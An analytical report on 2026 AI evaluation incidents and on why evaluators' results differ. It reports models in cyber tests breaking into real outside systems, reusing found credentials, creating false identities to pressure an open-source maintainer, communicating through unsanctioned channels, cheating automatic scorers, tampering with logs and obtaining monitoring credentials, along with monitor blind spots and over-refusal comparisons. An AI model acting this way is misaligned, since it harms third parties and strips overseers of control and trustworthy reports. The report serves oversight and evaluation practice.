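Irregular's other clients learned of the problem from Irregular. OpenAI (2026) published its own account on 4 August. Meta confirmed its case to the press the same week (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) and promised a full report once it had the facts (Globes, *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*). Google's case became public only on 18 September, when Bloomberg reported it. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*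 that Irregular had confirmed that all four developers' breaches were part of the same issue.

| Developer | Form of public account | Real systems the models reached | How the developer learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own reports of 30 July and 9 September | Three organisations in the first report, more outside parties in the second | Its own search of transcripts |
| OpenAI | Its own report of 4 August | One website | Irregular told it on 29 July |
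| Meta | Confirmation to the press in early August | One outside service | Irregular told it |
| Google | Confirmation to Bloomberg on 18 September | Three company systems, in May | Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July |

OpenAI's statement gives the same cause as Anthropic's. OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but the machines were online by mistake. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real domain. A model exploited the real site, then found credentials and used them to operate it. OpenAI stressed that the model had not needed a sophisticated escape. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way.

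Meta and Google have given far less detail. They have confirmed that their models broke into outside systems during tests by Irregular, but have not said how many runs were involved or what the models did once inside. Irregular's statements are the main evidence that these incidents had the same cause as the others.

### Where Irregular's account differs

Irregular published its own explanation on 14 August, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, in which a model plays a malicious employee who wants data from a company database. Engineers had picked a fictional company name without noticing that it matched a little-known real domain. In a handful of runs, the model targeted the real site. In one of these, it moved on to a similarly named site and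 obtained credentials posted publicly there.

Irregular's account matches Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident and OpenAI's case. It does not fit the other incidents in Anthropic's July report, which had different scenarios and victims. Irregular does not describe the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Perhaps a single fault in the network setup affected several scenarios, and Irregular described only the one that had hit several clients. That would explain why its spokesperson told Martin that the cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", though "same" is a loose description when the victims were different organisations. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of wording its account to make several compromises sound like one incident.

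Irregular's and Anthropic's incident rates appear compatible, but they may not measure the same thing. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, while Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about 0.4 in 10,000. Irregular did not publish the number of incidents or simulations behind its figure, which might cover all its clients and only the hardest tests. Anthropic's figure covers one client and many kinds of test.

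The companies have also described the fault differently. Anthropic wrote of a misunderstanding between the two firms, which suggests that somebody at Irregular might have thought internet access was allowed. Irregular wrote that access was available unintentionally. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of it, because the known incidents date from January, April and May. It is still unclear whether one forgotten setting went unnoticed all that time or a procedure failed every time, which would be harder to excuse.

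Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from all the relevant customers before publishing, yet Google confirmed its case five weeks after the date on The Blaze's account. Either Irregular revised its text later or the statement was incomplete. A week before the date on that account, Irregular had declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected, although it later said it had already informed the developers. A contractor has good reason to let clients speak first, but the public was left thinking that three companies were affected when there were four.

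#### Short deadlines and the case for internet access

Irregular's staffing and deadlines help explain how a fault might go undetected. Globes put its staff at about 35. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more on several models, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours, whereas AEF-1 suggests at least 20 business days for many evaluations. None of the companies has blamed the deadlines for the fault, but two or three days leave little time to validate every environment and review what the models did in it.

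Irregular argues that the incidents were also hard to spot because they usually happened after hundreds of turns, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of behaviour that an ordinary security monitor would flag. That is a fair point about reading transcripts, but a weaker defence of missing the open connection. A simple test of whether the machines could contact an outside address would have found it before any model started work. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called blocking internet access a matter of "basic control measures".

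Irregular argues that some tests should have internet access. Real attackers use the internet to find tools and information, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it would be in an attacker's hands. A developer could then release it with safeguards that are too weak. The argument is sound, and UK AISI followed the same reasoning, but it does not apply to the 2026 incidents at Irregular, because both Anthropic and OpenAI understood those tests to be offline. An evaluator who connects a test to the internet on purpose can at least set limits and watch the traffic.

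### The breach from OpenAI's own environment

The attack on Hugging Face began during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards, mainly an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in infrastructure that the test environments shared, and broke through controls meant to keep them off the internet. In the Irregular incidents, the models already had open access to the internet.

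The damage was also greater than in any single case at Irregular. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into other outside services, including a customer's environment at Modal Labs, a cloud company.

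OpenAI's monitoring partly worked. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. An alert is of limited use unless someone has decided beforehand what should end a test and who must end it. The agents also obtained a credential for the monitoring tool.

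### UK AISI's runs with the internet on

UK AISI's case differs again, because its staff had chosen to allow internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions close to those of a human attacker. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

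Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one run. OpenAI's statement of 4 August matches this and describes both actions. In one, the model reused an access token that another agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside providers. In the other, it exposed a server in its test environment to the internet. The server held material meant for a target inside the exercise. The setup did not work, and there was no sign that any real system had contacted the server.

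The environment was not as well prepared as UK AISI had intended. In some runs the prompt contained an error that led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules. The instructions marked certain systems as out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. The evaluation also had no live monitor. The institute's general security team noticed unusual data leaving the network on 28 July, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Even without a live monitor, UK AISI detected the problem in days, while Irregular and Anthropic took months.

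UK AISI had written the sandboxing protocol that other evaluators use and already applied finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so its staff knew what good containment looked like. They had earlier judged open access an acceptable risk for this kind of test and, by their own account, had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Was outsourcing the cause?

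The danger of these tests can't be explained only by developers handing them to contractors, because developers' own test environments have had similar problems. OpenAI itself ran the environment behind the worst breach. Anthropic also found misconfigured sandboxes among its internal evaluations, and models had made use of them but compromised no systems outside the sandboxes.

Running a test in-house can put the developer's own systems at risk. OpenAI's agents exploited shared infrastructure and obtained the company's secrets. The Irregular tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so an escape put third parties at risk but not Anthropic's network.

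There is still evidence that the contractor mattered. All four incidents Anthropic reported occurred in environments built by Irregular, and the search of 481 million transcripts found nothing as serious elsewhere. Models from three other developers were also involved in incidents during Irregular's tests. This concentration at one contractor would be surprising if careless developers were the main cause.

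That comparison has weaknesses, though. The affected runs were difficult and took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, while most of the other transcripts probably gave Claude much less reason or opportunity to look for outside targets. Anthropic's assessment also left out UK AISI's Mythos 5 runs, which show that a Claude model could act against real people in an environment built by somebody else.

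The rate of unsanctioned actions also varied by model. UK AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). The other five models took none in 44 combined runs. All seven faced the same evaluation, so a developer that sent Mythos 5 to an evaluator with open internet access took a larger risk than one that sent a different model.

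Outsourcing seems to have contributed to the Irregular incidents by leaving each company with only part of the information needed to notice a contradiction. Anthropic wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access, Irregular ran the machines that had it, and neither checked. Anthropic admitted that its large security effort that spring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". For most evaluations, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The same misunderstanding could arise between two teams in one company, but a contract makes it easier for each side to assume that the other has checked.

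### How a shared contractor spreads a fault

The Irregular incidents also affected several developers at once, which is a separate problem from the quality of any one environment. Suppose three developers each send a model for testing, and any test environment has a 10% chance of containing an undetected fault. The 10% is invented, since nobody has published a real rate.

If the developers use separate contractors whose faults are independent, the chance that all three environments are sound is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one failure is 27.1%. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three developers use the same environment, any failure affects all of them.

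| Developers affected | Three separate environments | One shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 90% |
| One | 24.3% | 0% |
| Two | 2.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% |

The expected number of affected developers is 0.3 in both cases. Sharing a contractor lowers the chance of any incident from 27.1% to 10%, but makes it 100 times more likely that all three developers are affected. A government that could cope with one breach at a time, but not several at once, would prefer separate contractors. A developer that only cares about its own tests should be indifferent, because its risk is 10% either way.

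A shared contractor might be more reliable than separate ones, since three clients' fees could pay for more security staff. If this cut the chance of a fault from 10% to 5%, the expected number of failures would halve to 0.15. But a failure at all three developers would still be 50 times more likely than with separate contractors, at 5% rather than 0.1%. To match that 0.1%, the shared environment would have to be 100 times less likely to have a fault than each of the separate ones.

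Assuming that contractors fail independently is also generous. Several evaluators use UK AISI's toolkit, so a flaw in it could appear in many environments at once. Evaluators can also share a mistaken belief, for example that a model with safety training doesn't need to be told that real people are off limits. The chance of three failures at separate contractors would then be between 0.1% and 10%.

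Sharing a test environment does help once a fault exists, because any client can find it and the contractor can then warn the others. Suppose each of the three developers has an independent 30% chance of finding a fault when it reviews its own tests. If each developer uses a separate contractor, a fault has a 30% chance of discovery. If all three share one environment, the chance that at least one of them finds it rises to 65.7% (1 − 0.7³). Something like this happened in July, when Anthropic notified Irregular on the 27th and Irregular notified OpenAI on the 29th. But the benefit depends on clients looking for faults, and Anthropic started only after OpenAI had disclosed a different failure.

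### Changes since July, and METR's reviews

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal evaluations. It has resumed both with the practices described earlier in place. For its internal tests, it built a classifier that checks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation.

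Anthropic found that its new live monitors would have reliably caught the three July incidents. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably have missed the most worrying one, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. This monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be useful, but these results suggest that an evaluator should also have one that doesn't.

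Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, increased manual review and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. It also plans to publish a white paper on best practice. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company had cut off internet access entirely until it had a new way to contain models. OpenAI and Anthropic continue to work with Irregular.

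OpenAI announced a review of how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, and of how evaluators should report incidents. For its own environments, it promised tighter network restrictions and separate infrastructure for risky projects. It also plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and pause work automatically if the problem is not resolved, according to CyberScoop. The automatic pause addresses a failure on 27 June, when stopping the test depended on the judgement of whoever was on call. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding live monitoring, finer network controls and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Much less is public about any changes at Meta and Google.

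METR's published findings concern Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two METR employees learned in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes, but shared infrastructure let them communicate through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days working together to make the automatic scorer accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. UK AISI saw a smaller version of this when one of its agents left public messages that later agents found and used. An evaluator who checks only whether each sandbox is closed to the internet would miss communication through shared infrastructure.

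METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR could use this access to determine how many runs had an open connection and for how long, at least for one of Irregular's clients. UK AISI also planned a METR review of its own runs. Neither review appears to have produced public findings by early December.

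## Whether different evaluators reach the same result

Even in a secure test environment, two competent evaluators can test the same model and report different scores, because each must make many choices about how to run the test and count the answers.

In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, initially differed by more than five percentage points. When the institutes shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together, they found that they had allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning and that their software extracted the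 final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

The gap was wider on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. This time the institutes had deliberately written different prompts.

| Institute | Maths score | Reading score (F1, out of 100) | Prompt on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
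| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

None of the reading scores is wrong. The UK's score better reflects what a user with a plain prompt would get, while the American score better reflects what the model can do with a carefully written prompt. The institutes chose old, easy tests because they wanted to study the process. Tests that give a frontier model tools and hours to work leave much more room for disagreement.

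### From the question to the score

Evaluators may get different results because they set out to measure different things. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to find a flaw in code. If the model may remember the flaw from its training data, or can look it up online, the test measures whether it can exploit a known flaw. But without internet access, the test no longer resembles a real attack. Three evaluators could each claim to have measured "vulnerability research" and have measured three different things. Gekker and colleagues worked at Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

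The difficulty of the tests also affects the result. Irregular claimed in an undated post, *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, that some recent models had solved nearly all of its tests of single hacking tasks, even the hard ones, while no model had solved anything in its new suite of longer attacks. An evaluator with only the older tests would have rated those models near the top of the scale, while one with only the newer suite would have rated them at the bottom. Irregular was promoting a private product, so outsiders can't check the claim, and newer models may have done better.

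Results also depend on which version of the model an evaluator tests. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer restrictions. Safeguards can change a result completely, since a model skilled at hacking may appear to have almost no ability if its classifiers stay on.

#### Prompts, harnesses and tools

Even a multiple-choice test needs a prompt and a temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, compared popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found that they worded the prompt differently and had default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.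 The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch AI repeated the test with the same set-up.

The harness has a larger effect when a model works as an agent, since it determines the tools as well as the prompts. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, switching harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The interface between harness and model also affects scores. On one agent test, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common format that most services accept.

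A more extreme case is GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7% with its standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on as it works. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other developers' models, because they all face the same conditions, while the higher score is closer to what Astra can do with software built to suit it. The higher score usually matters more for a safety decision, since a capable attacker would also look for the best harness. But Epoch AI warns that an evaluator who adapts the harness to each model may end up tuning it to the test.

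Evaluators do not need to match every setting. In their third joint exercise, members of what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) studied which settings matter. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran hacking tasks on two open-weight models, labelled E and F. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

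Most of the changes had little effect. Different prompts made no significant difference overall, and neither did removing one of the tools. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had hit the original limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark. Higher temperatures lowered one model's performance and left the other largely unaffected. The report's detailed analysis identifies the affected model as E, but its summary of findings identifies it as F.

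These results may not carry over to frontier models. Both models failed most of the harder tasks, and a stronger model might make better use of a larger budget. Settings can also interact. On one benchmark, removing the tool for running Python code multiplied token use by 13 for Model E and by 120 for Model F, because the models had to find workarounds. Removing the tool and also setting a tight token limit might have lowered the score much more than either change alone.

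Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's on the easier benchmark. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed all ten attempts at another task, apparently because it required a file from the internet that the environment could not reach. An evaluator who blocks internet access and overlooks such a task will report lower performance for the same model than one who allows access.

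#### Attempts and scoring rules

Evaluators also choose how many attempts a model gets and how to combine the results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. An evaluator who uses the average success rate will report about 20%. Another might use pass@10, which counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The average is more useful for judging reliability, while pass@10 is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who can keep trying and only has to succeed once. This choice would have made a large difference in the joint exercise, because some attempts succeeded and others failed on about half of the tasks in the easier benchmark.

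Scoring is harder when a model cheats. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

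| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | — |

All three estimates come from one evaluator and one set of data, so two evaluators with different rules for counting cheating could differ by a factor of more than 20 even if they agreed on everything the model did. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have managed honestly if it had tried. Leaving the attempts out avoids choosing between these views, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR did not regard any of the figures as robust, and relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's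 abilities were not far beyond the state of the art. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might not have seen the same behaviour.

Automatic graders add another source of error. Evaluators often use a second model as a judge because people can't read thousands of transcripts. A separate part of the joint exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The judge's instructions at first described only ways to fail, and the judge flagged some successful outcomes as failures. The team then rewrote the instructions to define passes as well.

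Results from the same exercise also show that passing a test may not mean a model is safe. One of the two models leaked less private information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi results, suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. If so, it would become less safe as its Farsi improved. An evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the model was safer in Farsi.

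### How much chance can explain

Evaluators can reach different results by chance alone. If one sees a model succeed in 3 of 10 attempts at a hacking task and another sees it succeed in 6 of 10, the model looks twice as capable in the second evaluation.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates that fits a small sample. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its centre and half-width are:

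- Centre: (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- Half-width: z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, the range for the true success rate is about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%. These ranges overlap heavily, so the results cannot show that the evaluators, or the models, differ. Even if the true rate were 45% for both evaluators, their results would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time.

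If two evaluators each made 100 attempts, and one had 30 successes and the other 60, the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates would be about 22% to 40% and 50% to 69%. That would be good evidence of a real difference, but it would not show whether the model, the prompt or the scoring caused it.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score around 77% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and chance could explain Epoch AI's whole spread on the test. On SQuAD2.0, the British and American institutes reported margins of less than half a point, so chance cannot explain the gap of more than nine points.

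Chance may explain why OpenAI and SecureBio reported slightly different virology scores for Astra, 55.78% and 57.8%. If both used the same 322 questions, the 2-point difference is well within the margin of error of about 5 points.

In the joint exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. Evaluators cannot learn how the model would do on other tasks by repeating the same 40 or 79.

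### Two developers test the same models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Both tested the same six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the exercise. The comparison is useful because two capable teams studied similar risks, though both had a commercial interest in the results.

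The Anthropic and OpenAI teams agreed that o3 performed well. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found o3 comparable to or better than Anthropic's own best models on most tests. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming overall.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests gave different impressions of which models refuse too much. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined fewer and made more errors. In Anthropic's tests, o3 had the highest rate of needless refusals, with high scores in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search for answers, while Anthropic put them in unusual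 simulated situations.

Misuse is harder to untangle. OpenAI found Claude less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic found Sonnet 4 about as cautious as o3 and listed o4-mini among the models that cooperated more with misuse. Several choices could have contributed to this:

- Anthropic ran Claude without extended reasoning in its largest set of tests, while OpenAI usually left reasoning on. OpenAI found that Claude did better in one jailbreak scenario with reasoning off.
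- In another jailbreak scenario Claude drew level with o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.
- Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4 both to run its simulated conversations and to score them. The judge usually could not see which model it was scoring, but it may still have preferred answers that resembled its own.

To test how Claude handled conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused prompts that people had written while attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude did very well, but attackers who had worked on Claude directly might have found other weaknesses. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

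Evaluators' results may not be comparable even when they study the same model and the same broad risk. Irregular and UK AISI both tested Astra for cyberattacks, but Irregular counted the challenges Astra solved, while UK AISI counted its attacks on forbidden targets. A high score on one would not contradict a low score on the other.

### What evaluators would need to report

Readers often cannot tell why evaluators disagree because they do not know how each one reached its result. Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what their reports include. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, called transparency "quite poor overall right now". AEF-1, the voluntary standard, covers working conditions and conflicts of interest. That information helps readers judge the evaluator, but it does not let them reconstruct the test.

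Governments have begun to fill the gap. According to CAISI (2026), members of the international network reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) followed in July with detailed advice for outside evaluators. Among other things, they should record:

- the exact model version, the company that served it and any known details of how it did so
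- prompts, temperature, reasoning effort and the version of the test code
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- the number of attempts, how the evaluator combined them, and the uncertainty in the result
- each change to the prompts or settings, with the reason for it and its effect

This list would have immediately shown why the three reading scores differed, because the difference was in the prompts. It might not have explained the maths scores. The institutes found the cause of that difference by reading one another's code and transcripts, which NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep. Publishing such records could expose the questions or, in biology and cybersecurity, the dangerous answers, but evaluators could still exchange the records privately, as the three institutes did.

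NAAIMES also recommends a safeguard against adjusting a test until the score looks right. Evaluators should experiment on a handful of questions, tune their prompts on roughly 70% to 80% of the rest, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. This is sound, but on GPQA Diamond it would leave only about 40 to 60 questions for the final result. With 50 questions, the margin of error at a score of 77% would be about 12 points, twice that of the full set. NAAIMES gives the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a larger test would need a smaller share for tuning.

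It is equally important that evaluators fix their rules in advance. Gekker and colleagues want the people involved to agree, while designing the test, on what counts as a dangerous score, so that nobody argues about the threshold after seeing the result. Similarly, METR applied its usual rule on cheating and did not invent one to make Sol look weaker, though readers can still dispute the choice of 11.3 hours as the main estimate.

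The biggest limitation of the advice is that it leaves out tests of agents, of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, although NAAIMES thinks many of the practices apply to agents too. SecureBio's virology questions fit the advice well, but most of the outside tests of Astra described earlier are of the kinds left out, including Gray Swan's attacks on safeguards, Apollo's tests for deception and Irregular's hacking challenges. The advice is therefore most complete for tests on which disagreements are easiest to resolve. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that more sources of variation enter as tests widen from a model to a system and then to several agents.

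### A common minimum or a single method

If different methods cause confusion, governments could require every evaluator to use the same questions, prompts and harness. Any remaining difference in results would then come from chance or from the model itself.

The main objection is that evaluators could all make the same mistake. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original set-up for the maths problems, they would probably have agreed on a score of around 90%, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the error. Agreement between evaluators is much stronger evidence when they work separately. Bowman and colleagues make a related point about behaviour in simulated situations, where the designer has so many choices that no single team can explore every useful test.

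A single method would also be easier to train for. NAAIMES notes that a model trained on a benchmark's questions, or even its format, may score higher than it would on unfamiliar material. This can happen without the developer cheating, because copies of a popular test spread across the internet and into training data. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a fixed format would make that easier. Keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly would help, but many evaluators would need copies of a shared test, and one leak would spoil it for all of them.

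Using diverse methods also has a weakness. When two evaluators use different questions, prompts and scoring rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, their disagreement may be weak evidence about the model. A developer could also use the disagreement as an excuse to ignore the worse result. With five evaluators using five methods, it could emphasise whichever score supports a release.

A common minimum standard would avoid most of this by requiring every evaluator to disclose the same basic facts and report uncertainty in the same way, while leaving them free to choose their own questions and harnesses. NAAIMES takes roughly this position. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders whenever evaluators compare models, but standardising prompts and settings only as far as the purpose of the test requires. For example, an evaluator measuring the most a model can do should be free to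 adapt the prompt to that model.

Evaluators could add a small shared baseline, as the institutes did in the third joint exercise, and then run their own tests. If two evaluators agreed on the baseline but disagreed elsewhere, their own tests would be the more likely cause. If they disagreed on the baseline by more than chance allows, they would know to check their equipment, as laboratories in other fields do when they measure the same sample.

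Even a common minimum standard can spread errors if it determines where evaluators look for them. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's own scores and investigate large discrepancies. That would catch many broken set-ups, but an evaluator who investigates only when the scores differ will miss mistakes that happen to match the developer's, and may keep adjusting a sound test until the scores match. Checking a random sample of transcripts before looking at the developer's score would reduce that risk, though it would take some staff time.

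## Whether the same model behaves the same on every host

Evaluators usually test one copy of a model, while customers may reach a model of the same name through a dozen hosts. If hosting changes the model's behaviour, the results of a safety test may not apply to the version some customers use. Accuracy varies between hosts, sometimes by a lot. There is less evidence on safety, and it comes mostly from small models.

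### What a host can change

A model's weights determine how likely each possible next token is, given the preceding text. The host of an open-weight model decides almost everything else, including how precisely to store the weights, how to format the conversation and when to cut off an answer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, therefore separates the model from the service. A model with the same name can come with different context windows, safety wrappers and precision depending on where and when a customer calls it.

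Quantization, which reduces numerical precision, is the best-known difference between hosts. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. A host can round them to 8 bits, which roughly halves the memory the model needs, or to 4 bits, which roughly halves it again. The rounded model is cheaper to run and usually gives similar but not identical answers. A host that runs a model at low precision may still be following the developer. According to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, the company published the largest part of gpt-oss only in a 4-bit format.

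Hosts can also get the chat template wrong. The template is the set of markers that show who said what in a conversation, and a model works best with the one it was trained on. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a new format and warns that getting it wrong will, at the very least, make the model worse at using tools. gpt-oss can also call a tool in the middle of its reasoning. The host then has to pass that reasoning back to the model along with the tool's result, but some software written for older models discards it.

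Sampling settings control how the host picks a token from the model's probabilities. Besides temperature, they include top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens, and penalties for repeating words. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that hosts rarely document these settings. It also found that even one model's own developer applied a fairly strong repetition penalty on its service.

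The inference engine can also affect a model's test scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 engines and platforms for running models. They then ran five open-weight models on five popular engines and a reference implementation, with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and test, the best and worst scores were less than six percentage points apart. But a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a school maths test, with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama. Some of the differences came from default settings that an engineer could correct. Others came from small rounding differences in code optimised for speed, which can change one token and then everything after it.

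Behavior may also differ because a host cuts off long inputs or answers, sends a request to the wrong servers by mistake, or secretly uses a cheaper model and charges for the one the customer asked for.

### How much accuracy differs

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It ran the questions of a 2025 American maths competition 32 times on each host, as Willison (2025) describes in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. The table shows median scores before and after several hosts fixed their set-ups.

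| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | — | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | — |

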